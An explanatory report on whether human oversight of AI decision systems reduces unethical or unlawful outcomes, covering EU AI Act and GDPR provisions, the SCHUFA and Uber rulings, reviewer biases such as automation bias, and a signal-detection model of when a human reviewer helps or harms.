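# Does human oversight make AI systems more ethical and more compliant with the law?

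## What human oversight of AI is and how its effect is measured

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risk of harm. A radiologist who checks the findings of an image-reading program is doing it. So is an engineer who watches a deployed model's error rates and can switch the model off. The EU's AI Act makes oversight a duty for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

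*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller definition, which researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law worked out at a 2025 seminar. Under this definition, an organisation must assign someone to oversee the system; happening to be nearby is not enough. The overseer monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The overseer need not be the user. For example, *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while an overseer watches the conversation for signs of danger.

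Gaube and colleagues judge oversight "effective" by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, likewise ties the word to a tangible effect on outcomes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Both make the statement "effective oversight reduces harm" true by definition. Research therefore needs to establish how often the oversight that organisations actually run is effective. The EDPS warns that simply adding a person to the process does not ensure better outcomes.

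### Five points where people enter

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hiring case. Applicants record themselves answering interview questions on video. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, gives each transcript a "fit" score between 0 and 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but can ignore them. Poor sound is known to cause transcription errors, which get worse when English is not the applicant's first language and can lower the score.

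Human judgment can shape this tool well before the manager sees a score. Suppose recruiters rated the 1,000 earlier interviews and marked people down for their accents. The tool would have learned to do the same. Chatbot developers use human judgment in a similar way in human feedback training, where a model learns from people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs.

Before release, the developer has to evaluate the tool, for example by running it on test interviews and grading the results. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the developer may have another AI model grade the results and have people check only some of the grades. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a statistical design in which the model grades everything and people grade a subsample, putting more effort into the types of case where the model's grades poorly predict human ones. Kim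 also finds very little guidance on how much human oversight to keep when validating a benchmark.

Once the tool is in use, the manager reviews individual decisions. In the hiring case, a warning tool shows her the transcript's word error rate and the audio quality, and she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. The EDPS says oversight may matter most at this stage, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

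A technician monitors the tool's results across many applicants and looks for changes such as a widening gap between the scores of different groups. Such a change may be drift, a shift in performance over time as data, users or conditions change. For instance, more applicants might start recording on cheap phones, and the tool would get worse even though no one had changed it.

Finally, someone decides whether to retrain the tool and on what data. A later EDPS *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes feeding user feedback into retraining or system updates. If the developer uses the manager's past overrides (her decisions to reject or change what the tool recommended) as new training examples, the tool will learn from her mistakes as well as her corrections.

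Ditz and colleagues note that "human oversight" usually refers only to people who watch a system while it runs. That usage excludes rating training data. But a bias that raters put into the data affects the scores the manager sees, and her chance of spotting it depends on what the raters did years earlier. An account of whether human judgment prevents harm therefore has to cover all five points.

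### Two meanings of "AI evaluation system"

In the hiring case, the screening tool evaluates people, as do systems that score benefit claimants or defendants, while the model that graded the tool before release evaluates AI. Practitioners call such a model an automated judge or, when it is a language model, "LLM-as-a-judge". *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one language model grades another's outputs against criteria or a rubric covering properties such as correctness, relevance and how well the output follows instructions.

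The person who checks has a different job in each setting. A manager reviewing a screening score is assessing one applicant, and a mistake harms that applicant. Someone checking an automated judge reviews a grade without seeing anyone it affects, but if the judge wrongly passes a faulty screening tool, the error can affect every later applicant. Evidence that people do one of these jobs well is therefore weak evidence that they do the other well.

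### What each layer can see and change

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Each layer repeats the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The layers differ in the information they receive and in what they can change.

| Layer | Overseer | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | One applicant's video and score, with warnings about sound and transcription | That applicant's assessment |
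| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and fairness measures across many applicants | The tool: stop it, warn the other layers and, more generally, recalibrate or retrain it |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the other layers report | The tool's use: stop it, warn the other layers, propose fixes for unfairness |

The people at each layer have only part of the information. A manager who sees one score of 54 percent cannot tell that applicants with a foreign accent score eight points lower on average. The technician can see that gap but cannot tell whether this applicant gave a good answer. The compliance officer depends on what the other two report. Much of the framework therefore deals with reporting between layers, and an intervention may consist only of a manager flagging a problem to the technician.

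The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The hiring manager both uses the tool and oversees it, and she answers to a group leader for filling posts quickly, which gives her a reason not to check the tool too closely. Writing the roles down also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The team also filled in its template for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These documentation exercises suggest that organisations can describe their oversight in this form and find gaps by doing so, but they do not measure whether any applicant or patient was harmed less.

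### What counts as a violation, and what counts as compliance

A violation is an output or decision that breaches a stated ethical standard or a legal rule. Some decisions breach only one of these. For example, if an employer holds that nobody should be turned down for a job because of a bad microphone, rejecting an applicant for that reason breaches the employer's standard but may break no law. Depending on the jurisdiction, it may be unlawful discrimination if the microphone problem mostly affects people of one ethnic origin. A study that counts only unlawful decisions can therefore reach a different conclusion about the same overseer than a study that counts every unfair decision.

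Researchers also have to state which standard of fairness they are using because, as Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Suppose 100 native English speakers and 100 non-native speakers apply for a job, and 50 of the native speakers and 30 of the non-native speakers are suitable. A perfect tool invites exactly those 80 people. It treats every suitable applicant the same, but the invitation rates are 50% and 30%. To equalise the rates at 40%, the employer would have to turn away ten suitable native speakers and invite ten unsuitable non-native speakers. An overseer who changes the tool's decisions to satisfy one definition therefore violates the other.

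Formal compliance means that an organisation has the oversight procedure and paperwork a rule requires, while outcome compliance means that its decisions are in fact lawful and meet the stated standard. Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing oversight that roughly match this distinction. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about the tendency to overtrust AI, and that a stop button exists. In the second, an empirical test puts overseers in front of the system and records whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. The checklist costs little, but an employer could tick every box while the manager approves each score without reading it. The empirical test measures whether oversight works, but small firms may be unable to afford it, and its result may not hold in another workplace or after a software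 update.

Some measures fall between the two. The EDPS checklist suggests that organisations track the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Override frequency alone is weak evidence of good oversight, since a manager who overturns a fifth of all scores may be overturning correct ones. A detection rate is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing where the errors were. One remedy on the checklist is to plant simulated anomalies and record how quickly and accurately operators respond.

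### Does it help, compared with what?

Showing that oversight helps requires comparing it with an alternative, so even a good detection rate is not enough. The obvious alternatives are the AI alone, a person alone, and some other safeguard.

The measured effect of oversight depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 applicants and a rule that accent and sound quality must not affect the result. The tool working alone breaks the rule in 60 cases. The manager working alone breaks it in 120, because she too reacts to accents. When the manager reviews the tool's scores, she corrects 25 of its 60 violations but also marks down 45 applicants whom the tool had scored fairly. That leaves 35 old violations and 45 new ones, or 80 in total. The employer could truthfully report that the arrangement cut violations by a third compared with the manager alone, or that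 it raised them by a third compared with the tool alone.

Suppose the employer had instead bought an automatic sound check that asks applicants to record again when the audio is poor, and this reduced the tool's violations to 40 with nobody reviewing the scores. Human review does worse in this comparison too. Official texts allow for this possibility. The AI Act directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite its other requirements. The EDPS states that oversight is no substitute for sound system design, and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have dealt with those risks.

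In real experiments, too, the result depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Where experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), had found this pattern with mostly older, non-generative systems. It called an improvement on the unaided person "human augmentation", and used "human-AI synergy" only for a combination that beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

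These averages are a poor guide to the effect of oversight. Most participants were doing a task with AI, not looking for violations, and "performance" could mean speed or creative quality. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 allowed the stricter comparison. One exploratory finding is relevant to oversight, though. The gain over people working alone was large when the AI was better at the task than the person, but not when the person was better. This suggests that some of the apparent benefit of a human-AI team comes from the AI alone, and that researchers cannot attribute an improvement to the reviewer unless they also test the AI by itself.

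### Three ways in which reviewers go wrong

In the invented example, the manager missed 35 violations and added 45. Psychologists and political scientists have described three tendencies that could produce such numbers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A person with this bias may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The manager might accept a low score even though the recording in front of her is full of static, or skip the recording because the warning light stayed off.

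Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises early experiments that found it in people who had watched an algorithm make a mistake. Research reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that it can persist when people know the algorithm is more accurate and lose money by ignoring it, and that it is often stronger among experts in the field. This complicates oversight because organisations tend to pick experts as overseers.

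The same group of people can both follow wrong AI advice and reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The public rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials and the cadets in about 44%. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, according to estimates from the study's model. Participants who kept their first answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.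 The public's data also date from 2022, while the cadets' date from 2025.

Selective adherence means following an AI's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) treated it as a separate concern from automation bias in officials' use of algorithms. A manager who doubts that people with strong accents can do the job might accept their low scores and replay the recording only when a native speaker scores badly. Her overall override rate would look reasonable, but nearly all of her corrections would go to native speakers, the applicants the tool was least likely to have scored unfairly.

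## What laws and courts accept as real human review

Two EU laws are relevant to the hiring manager's job. The AI Act requires the tool's developer to make oversight possible and the employer to appoint someone to do it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, which gives the employer a reason to show that a person took part. The leading court rulings concern the GDPR because the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet.

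### What the AI Act demands of developers and employers

Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the "deployer" (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

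The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do. In the hiring case, the manager would have to be able to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware that she may rely on its scores too readily;
- interpret the scores correctly;
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard or reverse a score;
- halt the tool safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

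The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". The second item mentions automation bias by name, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. The provider does not have to show that overseers resist it, and a clear warning in the manual might arguably be enough.

Article 26 requires a deployer, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system runs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and anyone who uses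 such a system to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a minimum hit rate (the share of real violations that a checker catches). Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If an employer trains the manager and gives her full authority, but then hands her 400 scores to approve in an afternoon, a regulator could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", but would have no figure from the articles to cite.

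The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick out a face in a crowd and match it to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those fields can do great damage. The two people may include the system's operator, according to Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The second check is much less useful if the second person simply trusts the first, and Article 14 does not require either person to work without knowing the other's answer.

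### When the duties start, and which systems escape them

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. According to its preamble, the regulation postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected.

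Some systems may never be subject to these duties. The amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market or in service on the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool that dates from early 2027 without either article applying to it. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, as the law firm Orrick also stresses in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

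The same regulation weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among people who work with AI, and now have to take measures to support it. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Article 26 still requires competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems, but nobody can enforce that requirement before December 2027.

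### How adding a person can take a decision outside the GDPR's ban

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) sets out Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The examples in the GDPR's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody invokes it.

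An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The legal effect of human review can depend on when it happens. An applicant who obtains a review after an automated rejection is using a protection under Article 22. If a manager takes part before the rejection, the employer can argue that the decision was never "solely" automated and that Article 22 therefore does not apply.

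The second possibility would give employers a strong incentive to add a person who does very little. Suppose the hiring tool automatically rejects everyone who scores below 40 percent, so Article 22 applies. The employer then has the manager click "confirm" on each rejection and claims that Article 22 no longer applies. If that claim succeeded, the rest of the GDPR would still bind the employer, including its rules on fairness and accurate data. But the applicant would lose the protection of the ban, the right to contest the decision under Article 22 and her clearest claim to an explanation of the tool's logic. The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers for this sort of reason.

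European data protection authorities tried in their guidance to rule out human approval without real review. Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog hosted by Leiden University, quotes the guidance as saying that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The blog adds that the person's involvement must not be merely symbolic. A hiring manager who watches an applicant's video as well as reading the tool's score would probably pass this test. But the test doesn't require her review to improve the decision, so she might still make worse decisions than the tool, for instance by marking applicants down for their accents.

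### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

The CJEU first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

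The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this division of labour. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain anything because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, traces this ruling to the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU also relied on the rights that loan applicants would otherwise lose. Having a loan officer make the final decision no longer settled whether there had been real human review, since the officer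 nearly always followed the score.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fit scores to employers, if the employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. It is less clear whether "almost all" would cover a manager who departs from the score in one case out of ten, or one out of five.

Like override rates, the test measures how closely people follow a score, which is different from how well they check it. It makes sense for a rule about who owes an explanation to depend on how much the score determines the outcome. But because the test doesn't measure the quality of checking, the ruling is poor evidence about whether the loan officer's review prevented any unfair refusals.

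### Uber: two reviewers and no proof of what they did

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. The part most relevant to human review concerned four drivers who lost their income from Uber's app when the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had human reviewers, and the court had to decide whether they had done any real reviewing.

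The law firm BDK Advokati describes Uber's procedure in *Uber judgment*. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well. On paper, this satisfies the European guidance. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court had found "meaningful human intervention", relying on Uber's explanation that closing an account required a unanimous decision by two employees.

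The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. It concluded that these decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible enough.

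Turner (2023), a barrister, translates the court's verdict on the reviews as "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Some summaries use stronger wording, such as "only a symbolic act" in Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The difference is small, but Turner's wording fits the court's reasoning better. The court found that Uber, which had the records, had failed to show what the two employees contributed, but it did not establish that they never opened a file.

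The Dutch ruling on Uber requires evidence of how each case was reviewed, and the number of reviewers is not enough. An organisation that wants to rely on human review in a Dutch court would be wise to record what the reviewer looked at, what the affected person said and why the reviewer agreed with the software. An interview is good evidence that a person took part in the decision, but it does not prove that the driver committed fraud. The court did not need to decide whether Uber's reviewers were usually right.

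On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, which the law firm Hunton summarises in *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had monitored drivers' behaviour and ratings and deactivated accounts without meaningful human involvement. The case began with complaints by 171 drivers in France. The authority also said that Uber had since changed its practices.

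Uber has appealed, according to Hunton. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disputes both the findings and the amount, and that it told Reuters its policies include human reviews. Sterling ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR. The parties are again arguing about whether the human reviewers described in a company's policy did enough in practice.

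### Britain and the United States put the test into the rules

The EU left courts and regulators to work out what counts as real human involvement. Britain has since added a partial definition to its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify. The act also permits solely automated decisions more widely than the EU does, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, it requires safeguards that include a right to human intervention.

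California's privacy regulator finalised a more detailed test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that fail the test for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must give notice, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Those already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

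In the Uber case, the British test would probably lead to much the same argument as in Amsterdam, because the court would again have to weigh the circumstances to decide whether the review was "meaningful". California's test would narrow the argument to whether the risk team understood the fraud signals and really analysed anything else, since the team presumably had the authority to keep an account open. The Californian wording is easier for a business to plan around and for an auditor to check, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper, with a training certificate, a job description and a box marked "other information reviewed".

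Both tests keep the incentive that the word "solely" created, because a business can still avoid obligations by involving a person. New York City's hiring law has a similar threshold, covering only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI act instead relied mostly on human involvement after the decision. People who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A business cannot use a right to appeal as evidence that a human made the first decision, but the right helps only people who know about it and have time to use it.

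The EU may also adopt more permissive wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal keeps the word "solely" but would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

### Twelve assumptions behind the rules

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight, which supplied one of the definitions of "effective", devotes just under half its length to disputing twelve common assumptions. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and machines interact, and three are about the overseers. The paper does not interpret the law, but comparing its list with the EU provisions shows which assumptions the law guards against and which it does not address.

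| Mistaken assumption | Nearest EU provision |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw | AI Act, Art. 14: overseers can detect anomalies and unexpected performance |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | No express duty in Art. 14 or 26 |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Art. 14: overseers can remain aware of automation bias |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | GDPR, Art. 22, as the SCHUFA and Uber rulings read it |
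| Overseers have the authority to decide | Art. 26: overseers must have authority |
| People and machines work better together | None |
| Overseers have suitable ways to override the system | Art. 14: overseers can reverse outputs and stop the system |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Art. 14 refers to interpretation tools as an aid |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Art. 14 aims oversight at risks left over after other safeguards |
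| Overseers know what to do | Art. 26: competence and training |
| Overseers are able to do the task | Art. 26: "necessary support" |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | None |

Even where a legal provision exists, it may not address what prevents real review. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Article 26 would give a regulator a good case against an outright prohibition. The regulator would find it much harder to act where managers only discouraged overrides or advisers had no time to consider them.

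Article 14 of the AI Act treats interpretation tools as a help to the overseer. The EDPS accepts that explanations can help people understand how a system generally works, but warns that they may reveal little about unusual cases, where oversight matters most. It also warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed output more convincing.

The clearest omission from Articles 14 and 26 is the overseer's intentions. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and the intention to reduce risk. The two articles deal with the first three in some form. A statute can hardly order someone to care about the outcome, but it could regulate the incentives an organisation creates, which these articles do not do. An employer that wants vacancies filled quickly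 could give the hiring manager the training, the authority and the stop button, and still judge her performance by how rarely she slows hiring down.

The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as autonomous, and oversee it accordingly, when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is stricter than the wording of Article 22, and organisations would gain much less from using a token reviewer. However, it is only advice, and an organisation would still have to find out how heavily its staff rely on the system.

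An employer can meet all of these rules with a review that makes matters worse. In the invented example, the manager corrected 25 violations and added 45. She could have been trained, watched every video, had full authority and written down her reasons, which would largely satisfy Article 26, the Amsterdam court and the Californian regulator. In his survey of oversight policies, Ben Green raised a related worry that requiring a human check can make a flawed tool look acceptable. Statutes and judgments establish what organisations must do and be able to prove. Whether the required review reduces violations depends on how many the tool produces, how many the reviewer catches and how many good decisions she turns into violations.

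## Theory of when a human check reduces violations

Before asking how often a reviewer is right, it helps to ask whether she is in a position to do the job at all.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. Their answer is the four conditions that the EDPS later adopted, each necessary and together sufficient:

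- causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see what to do and when;
- self-control: she can decide on any available action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

A hiring manager would lack causal power if the screening software emailed rejections before she reviewed the scores. She could still click "override", but the applicant would already have been rejected. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and one of their examples is a broken stop button. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate, whose approval every decision needs, from one who acts as a switch and can stop or change decisions that would otherwise go ahead. They hold that the right position in the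 process is not enough without the capacity, information and authority to use it.

She would lack epistemic access if she saw only the score, or didn't know that poor sound lowers it. Seeing the score too early can also do harm. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score can anchor a judge, who then notices mainly the facts that fit it. One remedy is to show the score only after the overseer has formed her own view.

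Self-control fails when the overseer is exhausted or drunk, or when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

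Overseers can have the wrong intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues imagine a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness, when the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper. They also imagine a racist overseer of university admissions who deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. He could still meet the other three conditions. Holding overseers accountable for their choices may help or hurt. If the manager has to file a report only when she overrides a score, she may let a score stand that she believes is wrong.

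This team also defines moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and the team deliberately leaves it vague. An employer can use the conditions to work out why a check is failing, but someone has to count the reviewer's right and wrong decisions to find out whether it is.

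### Hits, false alarms and the break-even point

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose doing this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well people or instruments pick out a signal from noise. In the simplest version, every decision is either sound or a violation, and the reviewer either lets it stand or overrides it. Three numbers then describe the situation:

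- the base rate *p*, the share of decisions that are violations before anyone checks;
- the hit rate *h*, the share of violations that the reviewer catches and overrides;
- the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of sound decisions that she wrongly overrides.

Out of *N* decisions, *pN* are violations. The reviewer corrects *hpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* decisions are sound, and she spoils *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Total errors fall only if she corrects more than she spoils, which means that *hp* must be larger than *f*(1 − *p*). Rearranged, the condition is:

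*f* < *hp* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions, 2% of which are violations, and a reviewer catches 60% of the violations but wrongly overrides 5% of the sound decisions. She corrects 120 of the 200 violations but introduces errors in 490 of the 9,800 sound decisions, so total errors rise from 200 to 570.

She would break even with a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, or one sound decision in 82. Alternatively, the employer could argue that a missed violation is worse than a wrongful override. The review would then be worthwhile if a missed violation were more than about 4.1 times as bad (490 divided by 120). That is easy to believe if the violation is an unlawful rejection and the wrongful override only wastes an hour on an interview. It is much harder to believe for the manager in the earlier invented example, whose 45 mistakes were also violations. Her false-alarm rate was 4.8%,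 well above her break-even rate of 2.7%.

The condition can also be stated without a base rate. If both kinds of error count equally, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, only 120 of 610 are. An employer can check this by having independent experts re-examine a sample of overrides, which is much easier than finding every violation the tool produced.

The derivation assumes that overriding a violation corrects it. This is true when the only options are to invite or reject, but a manager who changes a score from 40 to 45 may only be replacing one unfair score with another.

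A reviewer who helps when the tool is poor can do harm when the tool is good. The figures below hold the reviewer's rates at *h* = 60% and *f* = 5% over 10,000 decisions.

| Base rate of violations | Errors before review | Violations corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Errors after review | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 | 6.7% |
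| 2% | 200 | 120 | 490 | 570 | 1.2% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 12 | 499 | 507 | 0.12% |

A human reviewer stops being useful once the base rate of violations drops below about 7.7%. This is a problem for laws that require review of every decision, because improving the tool makes the reviewer's job harder to do well.

A reviewer can override less often by requiring stronger evidence of a violation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that signal detection theory separates this threshold, her criterion, from her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell flawed work from sound work. Her overall accuracy can hide a shift in her criterion, a problem that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) finds in much research on how people use AI advice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best criterion depends on the base rate of violations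 and on how harmful each kind of error is. If 2% of decisions are violations, sound decisions outnumber them by 49 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the reviewer should therefore override only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely to come from a violation as from a sound decision.

In the standard model, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer in the example acts when the odds reach a little under 4. If she raised that threshold to 49 without getting better at telling the cases apart, she would correct about 27 violations and spoil about 13 sound decisions. Errors would fall from 200 to 186, a small improvement for reading 10,000 files. To do much better, she would need to tell the cases apart more accurately, through better information, more time or more skill.

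The 60% and 5% rates are illustrative, and experimenters must measure the real ones in each setting. The same calculation applies when people overturn an automated judge's grades one at a time, although researchers can also use a checked sample to correct the judge's overall count.

### Violations that no single case reveals

Some violations show no sign that a reviewer could detect. Suppose the hiring tool invites everyone who scores at least 50. Suitable native speakers average 62, and equally suitable non-native speakers average 54 because the tool in effect takes off eight points for an accent. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. The tool then rejects about 16% of the suitable native speakers and 37% of the suitable non-native speakers.

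The manager then opens the file of a non-native speaker who scored 47. She may think the score is a little harsh, but about one in ten suitable native speakers also scores 47 or lower, and nothing in the file shows that this applicant's accent lowered the score. To find the pattern, she would have to compare the two groups' rejection rates. She would need roughly 70 suitable applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this wide with the usual 5% test, and someone would first have to establish, without using the tool, who was suitable. A manager filling one post may never see that many people.

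If a reviewer cannot tell violations from sound decisions at all, her hit rate equals her false-alarm rate. The break-even condition then becomes *p* > 1/2, so her overrides reduce errors only if most of the tool's decisions are wrong.

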